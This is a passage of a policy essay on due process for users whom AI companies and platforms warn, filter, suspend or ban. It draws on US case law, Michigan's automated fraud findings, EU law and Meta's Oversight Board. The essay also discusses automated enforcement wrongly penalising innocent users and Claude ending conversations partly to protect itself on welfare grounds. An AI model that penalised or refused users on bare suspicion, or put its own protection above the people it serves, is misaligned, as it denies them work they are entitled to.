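Each part of due process is of little use without the others. WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?* describes a private tutor and a college student whose Instagram accounts Meta disabled over alleged child exploitation. The student said Meta refused, for privacy and security reasons, to tell her what she had done. Neither woman could rebut an accusation without details, and both regained their accounts only after the television station contacted Meta. Discord's reviewers did clear thousands of users, but a bug left them banned.

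Companies have the most reason to resist giving users access to the evidence, because an exploiter who learns what triggered a flag can avoid it next time. American courts have faced a harder version of this problem. In 2012 President Obama, citing national security, ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, but that the classified evidence could stay secret. A company could similarly show users the messages it objects to and keep its detection methods and thresholds secret.

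An impartial decider can work for the company. In October 2025, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended that reviewers should not hear appeals against their own decisions. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, cites this recommendation.

### How much procedure is enough

No company could hold a full hearing over every warning. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out the best-known test for how much procedure a decision needs. George Eldridge had been receiving federal disability benefits when officials concluded in 1972 that he had recovered. They had sent him a questionnaire, obtained medical reports, and written to him with their reasons and an invitation to reply. He could have a full hearing after the payments stopped, and would receive the missed payments if he won, but a decision typically took more than a year. Eldridge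 argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped.

The Court ruled against him by six votes to two. It weighed three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much additional safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

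Eldridge's interest was substantial, but the majority thought it weaker than a welfare recipient's because disability benefits did not depend on financial need. It considered the risk of error fairly low because officials relied mainly on doctors' written reports, which a hearing would do little to improve. Hearings for everyone would also have been expensive. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure, had their furniture repossessed, and were sleeping in one bed.

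The two sides also argued over how often officials were wrong. Of the decisions that claimants took to a hearing, 58.6% were reversed, but these reversals made up only 3.3% of all decisions. The Court declined to rest its judgment on either number. Anthropic's figures for overturned bans similarly look high as a share of appeals but tiny as a share of all bans.

The test has no official formula, but its logic is easy to write down. Suppose an extra step reduces the share of penalties that fall on innocent people from e₀ to e₁. If a wrongful penalty costs its victim L, and the step costs C per case, the step is worth taking when:

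(e₀ − e₁) × L > C

C has to include any harm that real exploiters do while they wait for a decision.

Suppose ten of every 100 penalised users are innocent, and a careful human review costing $20 a case would clear five of them. Reviewing all 100 cases would cost $2,000. The review would save users only $50 if the penalty is a one-day suspension that costs each innocent user $10, but $10,000 if it is a permanent ban that costs each one $2,000 in lost work and files.

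The one-day suspension still calls for some procedure. An immediate message that quotes the flagged text and has a box for a reply, which software then checks, might cost 10 cents a case, or $10 for 100 cases. It would be worthwhile if it cleared just two of the ten innocent users. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court required something similar for pupils whom state schools suspend for up to ten days. The school must tell the pupil the accusation and, if the pupil denies it, explain the evidence and listen to the pupil's side. A short conversation is enough. It should normally take place before the pupil leaves, but the school can send a dangerous pupil home first.

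A slow appeal is nearly useless against a one-day suspension, because the suspension will end before the appeal is decided. The appeal can still clear the user's record, which matters if the company counts past suspensions when deciding whether to ban someone. A later review is easier to justify in that case, because the suspension can harm an innocent user after it ends.

For a permanent ban, the test favours reasons, evidence and a human decision before the ban becomes final. A company that fears immediate harm can suspend the account first and decide afterwards. *Mathews* is weaker support for banning first and correcting mistakes later, because back pay would have replaced most of what Eldridge lost, but reopening an account does not bring back a lost client or undo a missed deadline.

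The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the test treats procedure only as a way to avoid harmful errors, and so neglects the dignity of the person accused. The objection has some force here, because a teacher falsely accused of sharing child abuse images has an interest in being heard even if the account was worth almost nothing. A calculation that counts only access and lost work would leave out that interest. A company could include the accusation in L, but any figure would be a guess.

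### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Nearly every part of due process failed at once at Michigan's unemployment agency. In October 2013 it began using MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. When the two disagreed, the system could accuse the claimant of fraud, find them guilty and demand money without any staff member examining the case. MiDAS was a conventional rule-based program with no language model, but it was used to infer dishonesty from records, a task AI companies now give to classifiers.

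One of its rules spread a person's earnings evenly over three months. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then properly claimed benefits could therefore appear to have been earning and claiming at the same time.

The system sent suspects a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information, but did not explain why they were suspected. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, the system treated the silence as grounds for a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount, with interest, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when the agency took their money, after the 30-day appeal period had ended. The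 penalties went into a fund that the agency controlled, which gave it a financial interest in finding fraud.

The most widely quoted error rate, 93%, comes from the agency's first review, which found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 automatic findings. A fuller review, finished in August 2017, covered findings made between October 2013 and August 2015:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings of fraud | Wrong on review |
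|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Those rates imply about 44,000 false findings, or 70% of the total. The figure counts cases rather than people, and some claimants whose findings were reversed had still been overpaid through an honest mistake. Fraud, like exploitation in the sense used here, requires intent, and a mismatch between two records is weak evidence of intent.

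The second row should worry any company that relies on having "a human in the loop". Cases that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those that didn't, but 44% is still a terrible error rate. The two groups may also have contained different kinds of cases, so staff may not account for the whole difference. A reviewer who is given the same misleading comparison the computer used, and hears nothing from the accused, has little basis for disagreeing with the computer's decision.

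In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the agency for damages for violating their due process rights under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, about seven years after the automatic findings stopped.

### Constitutional rights stop at the company's door

The Michigan claimants had a constitutional case because their accuser was a state agency. In the United States, the due process clauses of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments bind federal, state and local government, but not private companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A company does not become part of the government by running a service that millions of people depend on. A federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in 2020, when the conservative media organisation PragerU sued YouTube for restricting its videos. PragerU relied on the constitutional right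 to free speech, but a due process claim would also first have to show that the company counts as part of the government.

An American user's rights against an AI company therefore come mainly from consumer law and the company's terms of service. The company writes those terms, which usually give it wide discretion to close accounts. The Constitution would apply if a public agency used an assistant to decide who had cheated on benefits, and it could apply if officials forced a company to ban someone. Otherwise, companies can use *Mathews* as a guide to fair procedure, but no American court will make them follow it.

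### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The European Union does impose such duties on private companies. Four articles of its Digital Services Act (DSA) matter most to a user who faces a penalty.

| Article | Who must comply | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Hosting services | A statement of reasons |
| 20 | Online platforms | A free internal complaint procedure |
| 21 | Online platforms | Review by a certified outside body |
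| 23 | Online platforms | A warning before suspension for repeated illegal content |

Article 17 requires the statement to reach the user by the time the restriction takes effect. It must give the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term the company relied on, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the outcome. A notice that says only "You violated our policies" would not be enough. The duty covers suspended and closed accounts as well as deleted posts, if the company acted because the user's content was illegal or broke its terms. Deceptive mass advertising is exempt.

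Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain. The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that the decision was unjustified. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform cannot make them by automated means alone. Some ChatGPT users say software rejected their appeals within a minute, which would be hard to reconcile with that rule where it applies.

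If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user go to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body charges the user little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. The body should normally decide within 90 days, but its decision does not bind the platform, which is a serious weakness. Users can also go to court.

Article 23 obliges platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, for a reasonable period and after a warning. When deciding whether to suspend someone, a platform has to consider the number of violations, their share of everything the person posted, how serious they were and, where possible, the person's intention. Considering the share corrects one of the errors that heavy users face, since a simple count treats five violations among 5,000 items (0.1%) the same as five among 50 (10%). A company that suspends someone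 only for breaking its own rules does not have to follow this procedure, though the DSA separately requires it to apply those rules proportionately.

### Why only part of a chatbot is covered

These duties depend on what kind of service a company provides. A hosting service stores information that users supply, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads the information to the public. The DSA was written with services like Instagram in mind, where one user posts and others look. A private chat with an AI model does not look like an online platform, because only the user reads it. Whether it counts as hosting is debatable, because the model produces much of the text.

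Anthropic accordingly told EU users in February 2026 that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the DSA and others don't. Its overview doesn't list the covered aspects, but under covered services it mentions working with its search provider to block illegal or prohibited web addresses, and taking action against accounts. Web search is therefore probably covered. Anthropic also says the EU's reporting templates do not always suit a service like Claude.ai.

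OpenAI has more features that resemble a conventional platform. Its users can publish custom versions of ChatGPT in a store, share content and post on its forums, and the company can restrict each of these. A user whose published chatbot disappears from the store has a good claim to all four articles, but the claim is much weaker for a user who loses an account over a private conversation, even though the loss is greater. It is not settled how the DSA applies when someone uses one account for both purposes and the company closes it over activity the DSA does not cover.

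### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in private chats too. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

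A permanent ban probably counts as a significant effect under EU data protection law if the person uses an AI assistant to earn a living. EU data protection authorities treat a lasting effect as a sign of significance, so a one-day suspension would usually not qualify.

Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so a company might hope to avoid it by having an employee approve each ban. In a 2023 case brought by drivers whom Uber had cut off over alleged fraud, an Amsterdam appeal court found that the human involvement Uber had shown was little more than symbolic. The same year, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a misuse score could count as the decision if reviewers nearly always followed it. No court appears to have applied this to an AI assistant.

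In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. The change would have made it easier to argue that an automated decision was necessary for a contract. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objected in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could then justify automation merely by building its business around it. European Digital Rights reported in its article *The Digital Omnibus* that member states had dropped the change from an early draft of their joint position.

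A later draft revived part of the idea in a weaker form. It kept Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, an April 2026 note by the Council of the EU. The draft would add a recital under which an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Recitals guide interpretation but are not rules. A company could then defend automatic bans more easily under the contract exception, but a banned user could still demand that a person review the case.

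The Council announced its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook*. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position. The existing Article 22 stays in force until the two institutions agree on a replacement.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's general policy, last updated in May 2026, commits the company to much less than the DSA does.

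| Step | OpenAI's general policy | The DSA, where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | It "may notify" the user with details and reasons | It must give specific reasons |
| Review | It "may reassess" after an appeal | It must decide the complaint under human supervision |
| Successful appeal | It will reverse the action | It must reverse the action without undue delay |
| Outside review | The policy offers none | A certified body can review the case |

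OpenAI's only firm promise is to reverse a penalty after a successful appeal, which is of little use to someone whose appeal it hasn't promised to consider. It may have good reasons for the loose wording, since a company sometimes has to keep quiet during a police investigation and has no reason to explain itself to a spam network. But it could list those exceptions and promise everyone else an explanation. OpenAI's legal duties in the EU also still apply, so European users may be entitled to more than the general policy provides.

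OpenAI adds that misusing the complaints process, for example by submitting manifestly unfounded notices, "may also result in action". Someone who has just lost an account for no stated reason could take that as a warning not to appeal. The DSA also lets platforms act against people who repeatedly file baseless complaints, but the remedy is to warn them and then stop processing their complaints for a time.

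### The Oversight Board's first account case

Meta has gone further than the AI companies by letting outsiders examine one of its bans. Meta set up and funds the Oversight Board, which ruled only on individual pieces of content until 2026. On 4 June 2026, the Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld Meta's permanent ban of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The owner had repeatedly broken other rules, and Meta had already restricted the account ten times. The Board found the ban proportionate to the threat.

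Meta reviewed neither threat promptly, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she happened to know. Its first internal review removed a sexual insult but missed the threats, which a second review found. The Board observed that a victim without such contacts would have had no recourse. Innocent suspects such as the tutor and the student in Maryland also depended on outside help, since it took a journalist's enquiry to get their cases examined.

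The Board also considered the delay unfair to the account's owner, because quicker penalties might have led him to change his behaviour. Some of the written rules were contradictory. A 30-day ban on posting could follow five strikes according to one Meta page and ten according to another. Instagram had no temporary suspensions. Short of a permanent ban, its main penalty was to stop an account from broadcasting live, which has no effect on users who never do so. The Board suggested a period in which users could read but not post.

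More than 750 people and organisations sent comments that met the Board's terms. Many said that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child exploitation material or had rejected their appeals within moments. The comments show that the same problems recur in many countries but, like the complaints on OpenAI's forum, they can't be used to work out how often such mistakes happen.

The Board set out five principles for Meta and other social media companies:

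1. Publish clear and complete rules on what leads to a permanent ban.
2. Give users detailed reasons, including the part played by automation or by a government request.
3. Share information between companies about accounts that make credible threats of serious violence.
4. Allow fair appeals, in which users can explain themselves in writing and humans review borderline cases first.
5. Publish detailed figures on account bans.

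The Board said that an appeal achieves nothing if it puts the same information through the same automated process, and this applies directly to AI companies. The Board did not object to using AI for appeals, provided that the system takes the user's written explanation into account. That is realistic, because Meta disables billions of accounts a year, according to Board member McConnell in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. No workforce could review them all, so the burden in the *Mathews* test is real. It therefore makes sense to save human attention for doubtful cases and for accusations that end an account at the first offence.

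The third principle could help victims whose attackers move between services, as this account's owner had done. It could also make a mistake more harmful, because several companies might act on one false accusation. The Board asked companies to share good practice on telling real threats from rhetoric, but its outline of the scheme includes no way for a wrongly listed person to correct the record.

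### What Meta has done since

The case was a pilot, so the Board made no formal recommendations for Meta to accept or reject. Before the ruling, Meta had promised on its page for the case, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), to carry out the decision, but the Board upheld the ban, so Meta had nothing to change. McConnell credited Meta for an AI support assistant, launched earlier in 2026, that can explain why content was removed and help users follow an appeal.

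One later case suggests that the assistant alone does not solve the problem. On 24 September 2026 Jasmine Ault, a marketing consultant in Toronto, lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and her Instagram accounts. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports, Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. She paid for a subscription that she believed would include human support, but reached another chatbot. Meta has not said publicly why it disabled the accounts, and Ault suspects that someone had tried to hack them, so it isn't known whether she was wrongly accused. But she received no specific reasons and did not see any sign of a human review, three months after the Board had called for both.

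Meta has since referred a second ban to the Board, which announced the case on 2 December 2026 in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*. The Instagram account's name contained a racial slur, and it had posted nothing except a profile picture of leaders of the Iron Guard, a 20th-century Romanian fascist movement. A human reviewer judged the picture a violation, and Meta treated its use on a profile as evidence of the account's purpose. The owner did not appeal. The Board will consider how much a company can infer about a person's purpose from such details, and says it expects to issue formal recommendations in its future account cases.

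## Safeguards before an assistant imposes a cost

The law mostly lets AI companies decide how to treat a user they suspect of misuse in a private chat. They could still follow the reasoning of *Mathews* and require more procedural safeguards as a response becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

The table sets out one way to do this. Its percentages show how probable guilt must be before a company acts. They are based on the assumption that a wrongful warning is as bad as a missed exploiter, wrongly applied filters are four times as bad, a wrongful suspension ten times and a wrongful ban 100 times. A company could choose other ratios, and the time limits are only suggestions.

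| Response | Evidence needed | Warning | Chance to answer | Who decides | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The request is too risky, whoever sent it | None | The user can explain and ask again | The model or a classifier | One request | The model answers after an explanation |
| Ending a conversation | Sustained abuse in that conversation | The model says it will stop if the abuse continues | At least one more message | The model | That conversation | The user starts a new chat |
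| Formal warning | 50% | None | A reply box beside the quoted text | Software, with people checking samples | 90 days on the record | The company deletes it |
| Stricter filters | 80% | One earlier warning | Before they start | Software, or a person if the user objects | 14 days | The company restores the normal setting and deletes the flags |
| Suspension | 91% | One earlier warning, except in an emergency | Before it starts, or within three days of an emergency block | A person | Up to 30 days | The company restores access and paid time |
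| Permanent ban | 99% | An earlier suspension, unless one act is grave enough | Before it becomes final, and again on appeal | A person, then a different person on appeal | Indefinitely | The company restores the account, files and plan |
| Report to outsiders | A legal duty, or a danger that outweighs the harm of a mistaken report | Only if it is safe | Usually afterwards | A trained person | Permanently | The company sends a correction to the recipient |

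To apply the 91% threshold, a company would have to investigate a random sample of cases at each classifier score and find the score at which about 91% of the users are exploiters. It can't just set the cutoff to 0.91, because a classifier's score is not a probability of guilt.

Companies allow themselves more discretion than this. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, the company need only "suspect" a violation to warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate a user. The same evidence could lead to a warning or a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says enforcement may follow when the company "learns" of a violation, which sounds like a higher standard.

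Anthropic holds customers who use Claude for high-risk recommendations, such as whether to give someone a loan, to a stricter standard than it applies to its own bans. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it, and the customer must tell the person affected that AI was involved. The same standard would suit Anthropic's bans, because a ban can cost a freelance programmer their income.

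The policy also forbids using another account to get around a ban. If Anthropic bans someone by mistake and they open a second account to finish a job, they have broken a real rule. Reversing a wrongful ban should include forgiving any violation it led to.

### Starting from good intent

Developers already tell their models to give users the benefit of the doubt. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to treat a user like a relatively trusted adult member of the public, and to imagine the same message coming from 1,000 different people. If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, most are curious or worried about safety. Assuming malice would insult them, and a safety warning gives the few with bad intentions little help. When a request is almost always innocent but occasionally dangerous, Claude can decline while acknowledging that the user is probably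 not malicious.

Anthropic says some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm others. That risk justifies refusing everyone who asks, but not penalising them.

The presumption does not always hold. If someone asks how to whittle a knife in order to kill their sister, Claude should refuse, and may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if the person says it was a joke. This reasonably protects the sister, but someone who made a tasteless joke may have to start a new chat to get ordinary help with woodwork.

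According to *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, listed "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" and asking clarifying questions when necessary among its defaults. The October 2026 version makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of the model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes that assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

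*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, discusses extracts that include a similar example. A user asks for pad Thai, and an old order mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should mention what it noticed and ask, rather than ignore the allergy or silently add a note to the order. The spec's new text also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants.

These examples are about preferences, but the same habit would help with suspicion. If an assistant says, "I'm hesitating because this could open someone else's phone," the user can correct it, which they can't do if the assistant keeps its suspicion to itself. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

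### The repeated request, step by step

Suppose a user asks five times how to get past a phone's lock screen. The assistant can't tell whether the user forgot the passcode, bought the phone used or stole it.

1. After the first request, the assistant gives a plain reason: "I can't explain how to get past a phone's lock, because the same steps would open a stolen phone." It then asks, "Is this your phone?" If so, it can explain how to recover the phone through the manufacturer, which requires proof of ownership.
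2. The user replies, "Give me the steps." The assistant assumes that its first answer was unclear, repeats the reason in fewer words and offers to switch languages.
3. At the third request, it says that asking again will not change the answer, and lists what it can do, such as help write to the seller.
4. At the fourth and fifth, it repeats the short refusal without accusing the user of anything. If the app has a pause after five refusals, the pause applies to everyone.
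5. The company records one unresolved request, not five violations, and takes no action against the account.

Giving the reason helps an autistic user who wants a literal explanation, and the short sentences help someone with limited English, but neither helps a thief open the phone.

The user's answer can also be useful evidence, even though the assistant can't verify it and some exploiters will lie. In the earlier example, a user who repeats a request five times has about a 9% chance of being an exploiter. Suppose the assistant asks whose phone it is, and 40% of exploiters but only 2% of innocent users respond by disguising the request, for instance as a scene in a novel. A user who does this then has about a 67% chance of being an exploiter, which is enough for a warning but not for stricter filters. Suppose also that 60% of innocent users and 30% of exploiters instead give a believable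 explanation, such as a forgotten passcode. The chance for a user who does so falls to about 5%.

If no answer could change the response, as with a request for a biological weapon, a question would only raise false hopes, so the assistant should give its reason for refusing and stop. Anthropic also warns Claude against asking more questions than necessary on simple tasks, since constant checking would annoy the many users who never looked suspicious.

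### What a second reviewer adds

A second decision-maker is useful only to the extent that they don't repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of innocent users, and the company penalises only those whose flags a reviewer confirms. If an independent reviewer confirms 10% of these mistaken flags, the company penalises 0.1% of innocent users. That share rises to 0.5% if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier and confirms half of them.

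In the earlier population of a million, 1% of whom are exploiters, the classifier flags 9,900 innocent users. The independent reviewer leaves 990 of them with a penalty, and the reviewer with the same blind spots leaves 4,950. If each reviewer also confirms 8,100 of the 9,000 exploiters flagged, 11% of the penalties are wrongful with the independent reviewer and 38% with the other.

A reviewer's overall accuracy isn't enough to tell which case applies. A reviewer who would suspect only 1% of randomly chosen innocent users might still confirm half of the classifier's errors, because the innocent users it flags are the ones who look most guilty. A company could test its reviewers by including cases it already knows to be mistakes, such as successful appeals, and counting how many they confirm.

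A second pass by the same model is a weak check because it applies the same learned associations to the same text. If the model took "payload" as a sign of an attack the first time, it will probably do so again. A second pass mainly catches errors that come from random variation. Suppose 80% of wrong flags come from misreadings the model always repeats, and the other 20% come from random variation and recur one time in ten. The second pass would then confirm 82% of the wrong flags.

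A related reason Anthropic gives for Claude to be cautious about acting alone is that its errors can be duplicated across many conversations. The same concern applies to enforcement because the company's enforcement classifiers are also Claude models. A model from another developer might make different mistakes, although it probably learned from much of the same text.

A second review is likely to help more if the reviewer has new information than if the same evidence just goes to a different person. Michigan's benefit staff worked from the same misleading records as the computer, and they were still wrong in 44% of the fraud cases they handled. A reviewer could see the user's explanation and check whether the suspicious words came from an uploaded file. Hiding the first verdict would also make it harder for the reviewer to defer to it.

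Review can also make errors more unequal. Suppose, as in the earlier example, the classifier flags 3.4% of innocent speakers of some dialect and 1% of other innocent users. The reviewer confirms half of the mistaken flags involving the dialect, because the reviewer misreads it too, but only 10% of the others. The company then penalises 1.7% of innocent dialect speakers and 0.1% of other innocent users. Review has raised the dialect speakers' risk of an error from 3.4 times that of other innocent users to 17 times.

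If dialect speakers make up a tenth of innocent users, the review cuts the overall error rate from 1.24% to 0.26%, but about 65% of the remaining errors fall on dialect speakers. The company might not notice this because the overall rate fell so much. It therefore needs to audit errors by group, both at the first flag and at the end of the process.

A company can measure error rates for different groups without asking customers about their race or health. Paid volunteers from each group could write harmless conversations in their usual way, and the company could run these through the classifier and the review. By Cisco's rule of thumb, measuring an error rate of 1.7% to within half its value would take about 940 conversations from the group being measured.

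### When Claude ends a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) limits this to extreme cases. Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed, or when the user asks it to. It is not supposed to end one if users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can't add to the ended conversation but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message to continue. The user can also send feedback through a button.

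This compares well with the entries in the table on cost, duration and reversal. A user whom Claude misjudges can get back to work in seconds, without having to apologise as the Bing user did.

The procedure is weaker on warnings, because steering someone towards another subject doesn't tell them that the chat is about to close. A one-sentence warning, such as "I'll end this chat if the insults continue", would let someone explain that they were quoting abuse they had received.

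The exception for people at risk matters because someone in a crisis may lash out at whoever is available. But it works only if Claude recognises the crisis, and a person who hides their despair may just seem cruel. Anthropic could reduce the harm of a missed case by showing a crisis line whenever Claude closes a conversation after abuse.

There is little evidence of how often Claude ends conversations. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Anthropic has not published how often it happens. A reporter for The Decoder tried to provoke Claude into ending a conversation, but it kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*). This suggests a high threshold, but it was only one attempt.

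In October 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules on how users treat its models, and the policy now prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them. Clarke's *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* quotes the company as saying that the rule covers only extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and testing are exempt. Ending the conversation remains the main response, both on Claude.ai and in the coding tool Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026).

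Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the rule does not explicitly mention bans. But Anthropic can suspend or terminate users for breaking any rule in the policy. An ended conversation had no further consequences in 2025, but now it could be evidence of a violation, so the user would have more reason to want a hearing. Anthropic could remove the doubt by promising never to count an ended conversation towards a suspension unless a person has reviewed it.

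A user can also have a real purpose that the assistant can't discern. EconoTimes describes a 2025 test by Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar in which ChatGPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite. The test had only 50 questions, and earlier research found that rudeness often made answers worse. Still, someone who read about the test might insult an assistant repeatedly in the hope of better answers. Some people with Tourette's syndrome also say obscene words involuntarily, and dictation software could type them.

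### Leaving as self-protection

A call-centre worker can hang up on an abusive caller without a formal hearing. This isn't punishment, because the caller has no right to the worker's continued attention. On this view, Claude leaving an abusive conversation is no more a penalty than Claude refusing a request.

The earlier test, whether the reason for a response depends on the user's guilt, partly supports this argument. If abuse harms the worker, it does so whether the caller is malicious or ill, so the worker may hang up in either case. For the same reason, hanging up doesn't prove the caller's guilt. An assistant may therefore leave to protect itself without a hearing, but its leaving gives the company no basis for adding a violation to the user's record.

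It is uncertain whether Claude has anything to protect. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly as part of its research on AI welfare. In tests before release, Opus 4 strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks, showed a pattern of "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when it could. Training could produce this behaviour in a model that experiences nothing, and Anthropic says it remains highly uncertain about Claude's moral status. Goa reports that in 2025 the researcher Kyle Fish put the chance of consciousness at 15%.

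A chance of that size justifies a measure that delays a misjudged user by a few seconds, but not a ban that deprives someone of their livelihood, particularly since closing the conversation has already stopped the abuse.

In an essay described in CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that Anthropic is training Claude to think it may be conscious and have rights, which would make AI harder to control. This is a stronger objection to Anthropic's explanation than to letting Claude close abusive chats, because a company could allow that simply to discourage abuse.

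Supporters of model welfare have the opposite complaint. *Anthropic lets Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations* welcomes the feature but notes that it protects the model only weakly, because Anthropic deliberately made it easy to get around. Locking abusive users out for a day would protect Claude better, but a user locked out by mistake would lose a day's work instead of a few seconds, so the lockout would need the same safeguards as a suspension. The argument that ending a conversation requires no hearing is sound as long as users can reverse it this easily.

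### Temporary stricter filters

Anthropic's stricter filters for repeat violators meet the table's criteria less well, because the company doesn't specify how many violations trigger the filters or how long a user must go with few or no violations before it lifts them. Anthropic invites feedback by email, including on how it explains these measures to users, but the invitation doesn't require anyone to decide a user's case.

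Innocent users can also get stuck under the stricter filter if its own flags count as violations. Suppose the normal filter wrongly flags 0.5% of an innocent user's conversations and the stricter one flags 5%. If the user must complete 30 conversations in a row without a flag to get out, the chance of doing so is 86% with the normal filter but only 21% with the stricter one.

The company could avoid this by using two thresholds. It would use the stricter one to block answers, but count a message against the user only if the normal filter would also flag it. An innocent user's chance of having 30 conversations without a message counting against them would return to 86%, and potential victims would keep the extra protection. A fixed end date would help the remaining 14%.

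These filters are easier to defend if they cover only the subject that caused concern. Someone flagged several times over phone locks might reasonably face closer checks on questions about breaking into devices, but there is no protective reason to check their medical questions more closely.

### Exploiters, backlogs and emergencies

Explaining a penalty could teach exploiters what to avoid, which is a reason to keep detection methods secret. But exploiters already learn a good deal from seeing which requests fail.

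Giving users reasons for a penalty can also strengthen deterrence, because innocent users can then correct mistakes. In the earlier example, a system with a 60% detection rate, a 20% false-positive rate and a penalty of 10 deterred anyone who stood to gain less than 4. Suppose that giving reasons helps some exploiters hide, so detection falls to 55%, but also halves the share of honest users who are wrongly penalized, to 10%. The system now deters anyone who stands to gain less than 4.5, and each honest user's expected loss falls from 2 to 1. If reasons barely reduced the errors, the drop in detection would weaken deterrence, so a company should test the effect before relying on it.

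A warning lets an exploiter try once without punishment, but this helps them little if the assistant refuses the request. If a forbidden request succeeds 1% of the time, one more try adds at most one percentage point to the exploiter's chance of success. Like forgiveness in repeated games, a warning weakens deterrence a little to stop a mistake from growing, and it tells an innocent user what to change. But someone who uploads child abuse material or starts emptying a bank account has already done serious harm, so the company can skip the warning.

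Scale is a harder problem. At the $20 a case assumed earlier, careful human review of all 11.4 million bans Anthropic issued in the first half of 2026 would have cost $228 million. Reviewing only the 398,000 appeals would have cost about $8 million, but would have missed innocent people who didn't appeal.

A company could instead review in advance only the bans that would do the most damage if wrong, such as those on long-used accounts or based on an accusation of a serious crime. If these made up a tenth of the total, the reviews would cost about $23 million. Software could handle accounts that one spammer registered in bulk, as long as a real person banned by mistake could still reach a human reviewer.

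If a threat is too urgent to review first, such as an account that appears to be running a fraud, the company can block the dangerous activity immediately and hear from the user afterwards. The block should be as narrow as possible. The company may have to stop a suspected fraudster from sending messages through the assistant, but it can usually still let them read old conversations and download files.

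A three-day review deadline would limit an innocent user's loss to about $30, using the earlier figures, compared with $2,000 for a permanent ban. The block should also end automatically unless a person renews it and gives a reason. This would have restored access for the Discord users whose bans continued after reviewers had cleared them. A late review would sometimes let a real exploiter back in, so the company needs enough staff to meet the deadline. For the gravest threats, a senior reviewer could extend the block.

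### Should the assistant decide at all?

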